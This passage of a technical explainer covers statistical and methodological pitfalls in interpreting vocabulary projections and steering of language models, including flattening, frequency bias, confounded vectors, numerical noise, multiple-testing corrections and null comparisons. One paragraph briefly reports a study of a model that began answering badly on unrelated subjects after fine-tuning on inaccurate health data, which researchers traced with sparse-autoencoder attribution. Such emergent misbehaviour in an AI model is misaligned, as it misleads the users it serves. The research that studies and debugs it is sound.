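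The obvious correction is to divide each token's logit shift by the length of its column. Zhang and colleagues did this with ordinary logits at a point where Qwen3-8B was about to switch to the wrong language, and the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. They warn that column length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages have long columns.

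The unembedding columns need centring before logit changes are divided by column length, which means subtracting the average column from each one, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does for GPT-2 small. The columns share a component that adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the output probabilities. Suppose that amount is 10, and two tokens have columns of length 4 and 5. Dividing without centring gives scores of 2.5 and 2.0, so the first token seems to benefit more from a change that made no difference to either.

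Some researchers delete a few of the longest unembedding columns before projecting a feature. This is reasonable if the tokeniser never produces those tokens, as one researcher suspected of several in a small Pythia model. Otherwise, it hides tokens that the model can write. A longer column makes a token's logit respond more to an intervention, so although the corrected list is better for naming the direction, it is worse for predicting the output.

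### Changes in overall confidence

An intervention that shrinks every logit by the same percentage flattens the distribution, and this raises most of the vocabulary without any concept being involved. In this example, the model strongly favours " Rome" and the intervention shrinks all logits by 10%:

| Tokens | Old logit | New logit | Old probability | New probability | Log-probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
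| " Rome" | 12 | 10.8 | 83.0% | 74.4% | −0.11 |
| " Milan" | 10 | 9 | 11.2% | 12.3% | +0.09 |
| " the" | 8 | 7.2 | 1.5% | 2.0% | +0.29 |
| 1,000 unlikely tokens | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8% in total | 9.2% in total | +0.89 each |
| 50,000 very unlikely tokens | −4 | −3.6 | 0.5% in total | 2.1% in total | +1.49 each |

If we rank tokens by log-probability shift, the top 50,000 are tokens the model would almost never write, and the intervention makes each one 4.4 times as likely. Filtering out tokens with less than 1% probability removes them, but then " the" ranks first, which describes the intervention's effect no better.

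Fortunately, flattening is easy to recognise. Multiplying all logits by s changes each token's log-probability by

Δ ln pᵢ = (s − 1) ln pᵢ + a constant

so a plot of the shifts against the baseline log-probabilities is a straight line, here with a slope of −0.1. The tokens also keep their order in the model's output. To see whether anything else happened, one can fit the line over the whole vocabulary, subtract it, and rank what is left.

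Flattening may explain the odd entries in the GPT-2 XL wedding experiment, where "OG" and "08" rose along with "bride" and "married". A 10% flattening alone would raise the log-probability of "OG" (baseline 0.0013%) by about 0.77 relative to "marry" (baseline 3%). If this is the cause, other tokens as rare as "OG" should have risen by similar amounts, but a table of only the largest increases doesn't show whether they did.

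Models also contain neurons whose normal function is to adjust confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is). These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost no change in the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional space. Writing to them lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits.

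To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then did the same with the normalisation's scaling factor fixed at its baseline value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the factor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect on loss much smaller, in some cases leaving little of it. They found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

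*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant), and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between raw and post-trained models. So if a fine-tuned model shows the straight-line pattern, the cause may well be elsewhere in the network.

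Projecting an entropy neuron onto the vocabulary always gives a list of top 20 tokens, but we can learn almost nothing about the neuron from them, because its effect comes from the normalisation and not from its direction.

### The pull towards common words

A related group, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often it occurs in the training data. The result is a list with very common words at one end and rare fragments at the other. To measure how much of an effect takes this form, they subtract the mean from the log frequencies, which gives a vector v with one entry per token, and calculate how far the logits moved along it. For a list of logit shifts Δz, removing that part gives

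Δz − (Δz·v / v·v) v

Suppose the tokens " the", " happy" and a fragment have centred log frequencies of +3, 0 and −3, and their logits shift by −1.5, +1 and +1.5. The fragment ranks first by logit shift. The products of shift and log frequency sum to −9, and the squared log frequencies sum to 18, so the coefficient on log frequency is −9/18 = −0.5. The frequency part of the shifts is therefore −1.5, 0 and +1.5, and subtracting it leaves only the +1 for " happy".

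Common words also tend to dominate projections of whole activations. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found this for vectors that summarise a text in three open models, and traced it to the directions to which the unembedding matrix responds most and least strongly. When they removed directions one at a time from a vector representing average word frequencies, removing these had by far the largest effect on the logits of the 100 most common tokens. If an intervention strengthens or weakens this bias towards common words, subtracting a baseline run won't remove the change, and common words will move as a group.

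*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) projects each neuron's output direction onto the vocabulary four times, after removing none, one, four or eight of the unembedding matrix's strongest directions. It then summarises each list of 16 tokens by how common they are in ordinary text. If removing just one direction replaces the common words with a coherent group, the common words were probably hiding the neuron's more specific effect.

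### General damage

Interventions can also damage the model's general ability to predict text. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered some layers at certain strengths, a punctuation mark became the most likely token. A plausible reason is that a model predicts tokens by their overall frequency when it can no longer use the context. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its predictions were to the token frequencies of its training data. Full stops, commas and " the" are among the most frequent tokens in English, so many kinds of damage should make them more likely.

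Repetition is another symptom, which appears in a next-token list as words from the prompt. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to restrain copying. When Stolfo and colleagues held its activity at the usual level during a repeated passage, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. An intervention that disabled this neuron would therefore make the model much more certain of whatever it was copying. Changing the words in the prompt is a simple test for copying, because copied tokens will change with them.

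Steering can damage a model's output before the intended concept appears. SAELogits' *Results*, a web page about a steering method, compares two features that both seem related to joy. One mainly promotes forms of "celebrate", with an average projected score of 100 for its top tokens. The other promotes forms of "appreciate", with an average of 18.3. Steering with the first produced a coherent, joyful story, while steering with the second broke the grammar without making the text joyful. At that strength, a list of the tokens changed by the second feature would probably have reflected the model's breakdown more than the concept of appreciation.

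Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, look for damage inside the model with a "contamination" score, which measures whether steering mainly activates features that are only weakly related to the target. They report that the score distinguishes successful steering from steering that is too weak and from collapse. A check that needs less computation is to reduce the steering strength. Concept tokens should stay near the top of the ranking at weaker settings, while punctuation and copied words should fall.

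### When the vector contains more than the concept

A steering vector made by subtracting averages contains every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. Gerlach's (2026) master's thesis, *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how a token list can reveal this before anyone generates text. Gerlach built a positive-sentiment vector for Gemma 2 9B from about 316,000 positive and 226,000 negative Yelp restaurant reviews. Although both sets are about restaurants, the subject doesn't cancel if happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about, say, the wait. If 70% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones described the flavour, the difference would still contain 30% of the flavour direction.

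Gerlach projected the vector onto the vocabulary. Most of the top 50 tokens were general praise, such as "excellent", "great" and "wonderful", but the list also included "delicious", "tasty", "fresh" and "warm". It also included "staff", "clean" and "affordable", which suggest a customer review as much as a good mood. A word like "delicious" is easy to overlook because it is also positive, so it helps to check whether each token would be a natural way to express the concept in a text on a different subject.

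The generated text had the same bias. When asked to describe a colour as a person, the steered model mentioned the smell of fresh bread. In a letter to its parents, it thanked them for home-cooked meals, and it presented a meaningful life as a recipe.

To correct the vector, Gerlach broke the difference between the reviews into SAE features and projected each feature onto the vocabulary. Gerlach then had a language model check each feature's top tokens, with instructions to reject any feature tied to food or restaurants. Without that instruction, the model often kept features that promoted words like "delicious". The vector built from the remaining features had no food words in its printed top tokens, and at the same strength the colour and the letter stayed on topic. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) similarly uses a language model to judge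 which features are relevant to the target.

The correction was only partial. "Recommend", "recommended", "highly" and their translations dominate the new list, and these are still words typical of reviews. One steered answer about the meaning of life discussed people's definitions of "highly recommend". Gerlach describes the evidence as illustrative, since it consists of a few sample texts.

That answer also contained the word "ingredients", so Gerlach checked whether the corrected vector was responsible. Given the same text up to that point, the unsteered model gave "ingredients" a probability of 75.6%, and the steered one 24.6%. He correctly concludes that the vector makes the word less likely, but this isn't evidence that the vector steers away from food, because flattening would lower any token that starts at 75.6%. Flattening alone can't explain the whole change, since "suggestions"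 and a thumbs-up emoji both overtook "ideas", the original runner-up. Gerlach treats the emoji as an early sign of damage, but it could equally reflect the intended concept, since a thumbs-up is a way of recommending something. The printed token lists leave out emoji, so they don't show which explanation is right.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a confound can harm steering. It compared vectors for ten concepts built from balanced data with vectors built from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. With a standard averaging method, the skewed data reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own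 method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543.

Some confounds produce token changes that look like success. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. If the model fails mostly on questions with the same correct answer, subtracting failures from successes gives a vector that favours the other answer. Its token list would show that answer's word rising, as one might hope, even though the model reasons no better. The paper suggests balancing the successes and failures by answer, swapping the answer labels, or removing the vector's component along the output tokens' unembedding directions. With the last option, the projected list can no longer serve as a check, because the correction removes those tokens' scores.

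### Corrections and what they remove

When the cause isn't clear, a general correction is to run many unrelated interventions on the same prompts, matched by KL divergence, and subtract each token's average shift. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does something similar for comparisons between weights. Unrelated matrices can have a similarity above zero, so it subtracts the average similarity of 64 random pairs. For token lists, one can also divide by the standard deviation of each token's shifts across the unrelated interventions. These invented numbers show why both steps are useful:

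| Token | Shift | Average in unrelated runs | After subtraction | Standard deviation | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained fragment | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Token with a long column | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.3 |
| " happy" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

Subtracting the average change under unrelated vectors corrects for the fragment, which rises whatever the intervention. It doesn't correct for the token with the long column, because unrelated vectors push that token down as often as up, so its average change is zero. Moving " happy" to the top therefore also requires division.

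Both steps can go wrong. If the "unrelated" vectors are mostly about emotions, " happy" will have a high average, and subtracting that average will remove much of the token's real effect. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates shifts in tokens that hardly ever move. A token with a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 5 for a shift of 0.05 and outrank " happy". Adding 0.1 to every standard deviation reduces that token's score to about 0.5, while " happy" still scores 2.9.

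Dropping untrained tokens loses little information if a proper test identified them, but deleting tokens just because they look odd is risky. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied promoted single bytes that begin Arabic characters, which look meaningless on their own. Rare tokens can also be a component's real target. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports small groups of neurons in Pythia models that specifically boost or suppress them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) also studies such neurons but leaves out the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, which seems a sensible cutoff.

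Corrections for confidence and word frequency are the riskiest, because they can remove everything a component does. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 410M that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, and the neuron moves its predictions closer to the true frequencies. Subtracting the frequency pattern because it looks like an artefact would remove the neuron's main effect and leave a list of minor side effects, which someone might then try to interpret. It's safer to report the size of the part removed, for example "all logits shrank by 10%", next to the corrected list. If that part accounts for most of the change, it is probably the best description of the intervention.

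## How large must a shift be before it counts as real?

No single threshold works for every token. A log-probability shift of 0.3 can be solid evidence for one token and noise for another, depending on how much each token's score varies when nothing relevant has changed. This variation comes from rounding, the choice of prompts and, if a researcher can see only generated text, random sampling. Sorting 100,000 tokens by shift also puts the tokens most inflated by noise at the top. Even when a shift is too large to be noise, any vector of the same length might have caused it.

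### Running the same prompt twice

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many open models run, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this affects parallel calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), and that tiny differences in logits can change the chosen token when the leading candidates are close.

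The order of addition can depend on the batch, the group of prompts a GPU processes together, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits when other people's prompts run beside it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a main reason why most hosted models appear nondeterministic to users.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when the same question is rerun. They ran each test question 50 times in BF16 on a single GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 filled with random other questions, and compared the runs only up to the point where their texts diverged. For about 90% of the ten most likely tokens at each position, the highest and lowest probabilities across the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the gap reached 5%. This noise grew with batch size but was similar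 across four kinds of GPU and across models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models that run on several GPUs may be noisier.

The 90% of tokens whose probabilities barely varied are weak evidence of stability, because about 90% of them had average probabilities below 10%. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but softmax hid this variation when probabilities were near 0 or 1. At a probability of 50%, a gap of 5 percentage points corresponds to about 0.2 logits. The same logit shift barely changes the probability of a token at 0.001%, but it changes the log-probability by about 0.2 and so affects the token's place in a list sorted by log-probability shift.

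Rounding also limits the smallest shift a researcher can see. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125. If a model outputs its logits in BF16, a true rise from 20 to 20.05 shows up as no change, and a true rise from 20 to 20.07 shows up as a rise of 0.125. Many tokens with exactly equal shifts are a sign of this rounding.

Some of the measured shifts could be numerical noise. To estimate how much, one can run the baseline twice in different batches and subtract one run from the other. An intervention's shifts should be well above the largest difference between the two baseline runs. Using the same batch for the baseline and intervened runs helps, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes custom GPU code that gives bit-for-bit identical outputs however the prompts are batched. Even then, the intervention changes the numbers, so they round differently in the intervened run. For a very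 weak intervention, these rounding differences may be as large as the effect. Repeating a few prompts in 32-bit precision, which takes about twice the memory, is a good way to check for this.

A hosted model can also change between runs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes. Anyone comparing a fine-tuned model with its original through a hosted service should collect both sets of scores in the same period, preferably alternating between the two models.

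### Prompts as the unit of evidence

Prompts usually cause far more variation than rounding. A paired design corrects for this by comparing each prompt with itself. Suppose the log-probability of " happy" has a standard deviation of 2.5 across prompts, and the intervention raises it by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. With 50 prompts for the baseline and 50 different ones for the intervention, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error (its typical error from the choice of prompts) of 0.5, so a shift of 0.3 would be too small to distinguish from noise. With the same 50 prompts in both runs, the standard error is 0.4/√50, or 0.057, and the shift is more than five times as large.

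The bootstrap gives an interval for the average paired shift without assuming that the shifts follow a bell curve. If there are 50 prompts, the researcher draws 50 from them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their shifts. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used 2,000 resamples of 64 prompts. Their score was a ratio of two average effects, and they recalculated both averages in every resample to keep each prompt's results together.

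Resampling token positions instead of prompts gives intervals that are too narrow, because positions within a text share its subject and style. Suppose a researcher measures 50 positions in each of 20 prompts, and the shifts at two positions in the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 measurements then carry as much information about the average shift as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

independent ones, and an interval that treats them as independent is less than a third of the proper width. The 1,024 positions in the TokenChange method come from only 32 prompts, so 32 is the safer number to use.

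Prompts that reword the same fact are not independent samples. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested an Italian-English model, Minerva-7B, on 125 prompts that presented each of 25 falsehoods in five ways. They compared the five versions of each falsehood with one another, and warned that ordinary intervals over the 125 prompts would be overconfident. If a set contains ten sentences about the Colosseum, a bootstrap should include or leave out all ten together.

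### When only generated text is available

When a model returns text but no scores, a researcher has to estimate each token's probability by counting how often the model writes it, and these counts vary by chance. In the five-token example, " happy" rose from 4.9% to 12.1%. With 100 samples from each run, the expected counts are about 5 and 12, and the standard error of the difference is 3.9 percentage points, so the true difference of 7.2 points is only 1.8 standard errors. With 1,000 samples from each run, it is 5.8 standard errors.

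Counting works badly for rare tokens. If a token never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of samples). A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is a hundredfold increase, but in 1,000 samples the token would almost certainly not appear before the intervention and would appear only about once after it. When samples are longer, it's best to count each token at most once per sample, because a single story about a wedding may contain "bride" ten times, and those repeats aren't independent evidence.

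Comparing models by their text instead of their log-probabilities loses a lot of information. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models and tried to tell them from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a method based on 50-token texts from 25 prompts scored 0.67. Their method, which used the log-probabilities of one output token after the prompt "x", scored 0.92.

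Services that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the top few tokens. In September 2025, 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. When a token was missing from one response, the team gave it the lowest log-probability in that response. This is cautious, because the true value can't be higher, but it can hide most of a shift. If a token's log-probability rises from −12 to −3 and the lowest baseline value returned is −6, the measured rise is 3 instead of 9.

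### Why every list has a striking top

Suppose an intervention does nothing, and each token's average shift is noise with a standard error of 0.1. One token chosen in advance will probably show a shift of less than 0.1 in either direction. But the largest of 100,000 independent values from a bell curve averages about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the top token in the list will show a rise of around 0.44 and seem to have become 55% more likely. The twentieth token will show a rise of about 0.35, and the tokens at the bottom of the list will show falls of similar size.

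Token shifts are not independent, however. Tokens with similar unembedding columns tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer chances for an extreme value. As an extreme example, if the vocabulary consisted of 1,000 groups of 100 tokens that always moved identically, the largest value would average 3.2 standard deviations instead of 4.4. The top 100 tokens would then all belong to one group, so noise alone could produce a list with an obvious theme. On the other hand, if some tokens are much noisier than others, for instance because they have long unembedding columns, the largest shift can be far more than 4.4 times the typical token's standard deviation. The 4.4 figure is useful as a warning that noise can produce large shifts, but the threshold itself has to be estimated from the data.

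Selecting the tokens with the largest measured shifts also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true shifts across the vocabulary and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured shifts then have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest will be about 0.62. On average, half of that is noise, so the token's true shift is about 0.31.

### Testing 100,000 tokens at once

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, an unaffected token has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so testing 100,000 unaffected tokens gives about 5,000 false alarms.

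The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100,000 tokens, a token's shift counts as real only if its p-value is below 0.05/100,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the list to at most 5%.

Some tests can't produce a p-value that small from a modest number of prompts. The sign-flip test is a natural choice for paired shifts. If the intervention has no effect on a token and the noise is symmetric, each prompt's shift is equally likely to be positive or negative. One can therefore flip the signs in every possible combination and see how often the average is as far from zero as the observed one. With n prompts there are 2ⁿ combinations. The most extreme result possible is that all the shifts have the same sign and only the original pattern and its mirror image are as extreme, which gives

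smallest two-sided p = 2 / 2ⁿ

The smallest possible p-value is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 21 prompts and 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ with 22. With fewer than 22 prompts, no token could pass the Bonferroni threshold, however strongly and consistently it moved.

A better version of the test flips the signs of all the token shifts in a prompt together. After each round of flips, the researcher recalculates every token's average shift divided by its standard error and records only the largest value in the vocabulary, ignoring sign. A token passes if its value before any flips, also ignoring sign, exceeds 95% of these maxima. This version also limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it accounts for correlations between tokens, since related tokens flip together. It treats the vocabulary as one test, so six prompts are enough in principle (the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03), although six would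 detect only very consistent effects.

Holm's method is a slightly less strict form of the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Davide and Collovà used it to test whether Minerva-7B internally distinguishes risky prompts from harmless controls in twelve categories. Four categories had p below 0.05, but only two remained significant after the correction. The two smallest p-values, 0.0020 and 0.0029, were below their thresholds of 0.05/12 and 0.05/11, while the third, 0.0177, was above 0.05/10.

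For a list of tokens, it's often more sensible to tolerate a few errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries among those kept. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and keeps the first k tokens. Suppose the 200th smallest p-value among 100,000 tokens is just under 0.0001, which is 0.05 × 200/100,000, and no later one meets its own threshold. The procedure keeps 200 tokens. Chance alone would put about ten unaffected tokens below 0.0001, which is 5% of the 200. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. For arbitrary correlations, the threshold has to be about twelve times stricter with a vocabulary of this size.

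None of these tests is very informative when applied to raw log-probability shifts, because raising one logit slightly lowers every other token's log-probability. With enough prompts, almost the entire vocabulary will show a shift significantly different from zero. Testing logit shifts relative to the vocabulary's median shift mostly removes this common movement. Showing that the remaining shifts are specific to the vector requires a comparison with other interventions.

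### Choosing tokens on one set of prompts and measuring them on another

Held-out prompts are a simpler way to guard against selection bias. The researcher picks the top 20 tokens using half of the prompts, then estimates their shifts on the other half. A token that reached the top only by luck should have an average shift of about zero on the new prompts. In the earlier example, the estimated shift of 0.62 should drop to about 0.31, which is an unbiased estimate of the token's effect.

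The test on the second half also needs a much weaker correction, because it covers 20 tokens instead of 100,000. The Bonferroni threshold becomes 0.0025, which a sign-flip test can reach with ten prompts. However, the list comes from less data, so it may miss tokens with real shifts. Swapping the two halves and keeping tokens that do well both times recovers some of the lost information.

Related prompts need to stay in the same half. If one half contains "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the other contains a rewording of it, an effect specific to the Colosseum will seem to replicate. The held-out prompts also should not be used to build the vector or choose its strength. Shih and colleagues built their steering vectors from 45 prompts, chose the layer and strength on another 32, and made their main comparison on 64 unused prompts.

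One can also select candidates with one method and test them with another. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that began to behave badly on other subjects after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They used derivatives to estimate how much each SAE feature favoured the bad answer over the good one, averaged the estimates over tokens and prompts to reduce noise, and took the top 100 features. They then steered with each feature, sampled new answers and had GPT-5 grade them. A feature that ranked high only because the derivative was a poor approximation would probably fail the steering test.

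### What the comparison interventions rule out

Statistical tests show that a shift is consistent, while a null shows what a less interesting intervention would have done. Which explanations remain possible depends on the null.

| Null | What it keeps from the original experiment | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size, layer and positions of the change | Any change of this size has the same effect |
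| Randomly chosen SAE features | The use of a direction found in the model | Most of the model's own directions have the same effect |
| Another task's steering vector | The method of building the vector | The method gives this result whatever the task |
| Vector built after shuffling the labels | The texts and the method | Chance differences between two groups of texts explain the result |
| Model with randomised weights | The architecture and the analysis | The analysis gives such results without any learned computation |

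A random direction is the easiest null to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any particular direction, so it overlaps little with any direction the model uses. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a stricter comparison, plotting the effects of their 100 selected features against a grey band that showed the typical range for random features. Many of the selected features lay outside the band, but a few would do so by chance. If the band covers the middle 95% of random features, for example, about five of 100 randomly chosen features would fall outside it.

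Shuffling the labels splits the texts into two random groups whose average activations are nearly equal, so the vector between them is usually much shorter than the one from the real labels. Using the shuffled vector at its natural length tests whether the difference between the real groups is larger than chance, while scaling it up to the real vector's length tests whether the direction matters.

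Shih and colleagues show how much the choice of null can change a conclusion. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of changing verbs from present to past tense, shuffled the answers among the examples, and added a steering vector to restore the correct behaviour. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, using English-to-Spanish translation. The score is the gain in log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from patching in activations from the unshuffled prompt at every later layer. All the vectors tested on a given model had the same length. Brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals.

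| Added vector | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.54 [0.38, 0.72] | 0.82 [0.60, 1.08] |
| Another task's steering vector | 0.67 [0.51, 0.84] | −0.03 [−0.27, 0.19] |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.61 [0.33, 0.93] | 0.09 [−0.09, 0.24] |
| Random direction | 0.18 [0.09, 0.27] | −0.32 [−0.50, −0.17] |

In Llama, only the task's own vector helped much. In Qwen, that vector beat the random direction by a wide margin, but a vector for a different task worked at least as well. A researcher who had tested only the random direction would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to verb tense. The random directions also had clear effects, one helpful and one harmful, so zero is the wrong baseline in both models.

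The intervals in that table describe variation between prompts. Shih and colleagues used one random direction per model, so they don't show how much random directions differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for a p-value based on B draws from a null:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p is 0.5 with one random direction, 0.048 with 20, and 0.0099 with 100. To apply this test to a whole list of tokens, the researcher can record the largest shift in the vocabulary for each random direction and compare the shift of the real vector's top token with those maxima. If some tokens move a lot under any intervention, the researcher should first divide their shifts by their usual variability, as in the previous section.

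The choice of outcome also matters. Davide and Collovà found 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B repeated a falsehood from the prompt even though a Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens at some layer. They removed the false answer's lens direction from the residual stream and reran the model. For comparison, they removed a random direction, an unrelated token's direction, and the true answer's direction.

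| Removed direction | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 22 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| True answer | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| Random | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| Unrelated token | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Removing a random direction changed the answer in more than a quarter of cases but corrected none, so counting only changed answers would have made it seem to work. Removing the direction of the true answer changed 12 answers and also corrected none, so disturbing the model doesn't seem to be enough to correct its answers. The real intervention and the random removal used the same 25 prompts, so the comparison is paired. Their outcomes differed on 11 prompts, all in favour of the real intervention, which gives p = 2/2¹¹, or about 0.001.

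The result is narrow because 18 of the 25 prompts presented the falsehood in the same way. Removing the false answer's direction also made three answers worse. Two people who didn't know which intervention they were judging agreed on whether the answer had been corrected in 84% of cases in that condition. An automatic text check found no corrections for the true answer or the unrelated token. These zeros are probably accurate, since the check tended to count too many corrections.

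Davide and Collovà also checked that the method removes its intended target. On 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, ablating the direction of the true answer made that answer disappear in 99 cases, while ablating a random direction did so in three. Such a positive control is worth running before any null comparison, because an intervention that doesn't have its intended effect will look harmless in every comparison.

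### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem.

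Its first demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights, so the network can't have learned anything about sentiment. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and tested many directions in its activations. Some correlated with whether a review was positive, with p below 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of directions tested, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive that correction.

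Harder cases remain after correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports an experiment that trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment from each layer of pretrained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Every pretrained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the classifiers identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words were in the text, and words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment. Comparing the classifiers with guessing therefore did not show what the network had learned to compute.

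The same thing could happen with token lists. Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector by subtracting the average residual stream on mournful texts from the average on joyful ones, in a model that uses the same matrix to read and write tokens. The joyful texts contain more joyful words, so their average will lean towards those words' vectors even if the layers do nothing useful. Projecting the difference onto the vocabulary could then return " happy" and " joy" from a model whose layers were random. The right null would randomise the layers but keep the trained token matrix. A fully randomised model would be too easy to beat, since a random token matrix would not group joyful words together.

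The paper's argument is limited because its own experiments cover only classifiers on three tasks, and its evidence about interventions comes from other studies. It also calls beating a random network a low bar. A result can pass every test against chance and still fit several explanations. In the paper's simplest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Keeping only one component, whichever it is, reproduces the output perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't show which one the system uses. Intervening on each component separately shows that the system uses both.

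The paper sensibly exempts exploratory work from the demand for nulls, since the purpose of that work is to find hypotheses. A researcher scanning thousands of features for something worth studying doesn't need a p-value for every token, but does need p-values or a fresh experiment before claiming that a feature promotes particular tokens.

### Detectable shifts and important ones

With enough data, trivial changes become detectable. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation by averaging log-probabilities over ten responses from each version of a model. They pooled the responses, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and checked how often the random groups differed as much as the real ones. A change that small may have no visible effect on anything the model writes. Similarly, a log-probability shift of 0.01 with a standard deviation of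 0.4 across prompts reaches two standard errors with 6,400 prompts, but it makes the token only about 1% more likely.

It is also a mistake to treat a non-significant shift as zero. In the Minerva-7B study, the average difference between risky and harmless prompts was −2.5 for the "harm awareness" category and −1.0 for "confidentiality". Only the confidentiality difference was significant, mainly because the harm awareness difference was based on four pairs of prompts instead of ten. Sorting tokens by p-value can mislead in the same way, because it favours tokens that shift slightly but very consistently.

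It's better to rank tokens by the size of their shift, show the interval for each, and decide beforehand how large a shift must be to matter. If the minimum is a 50% increase in probability, which is a rise of 0.41 in log-probability, a token counts only if its whole interval lies above 0.41. If the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.60, the true shift could be above or below the minimum. An interval from 0.01 to 0.03 indicates a real shift that is too small to matter.

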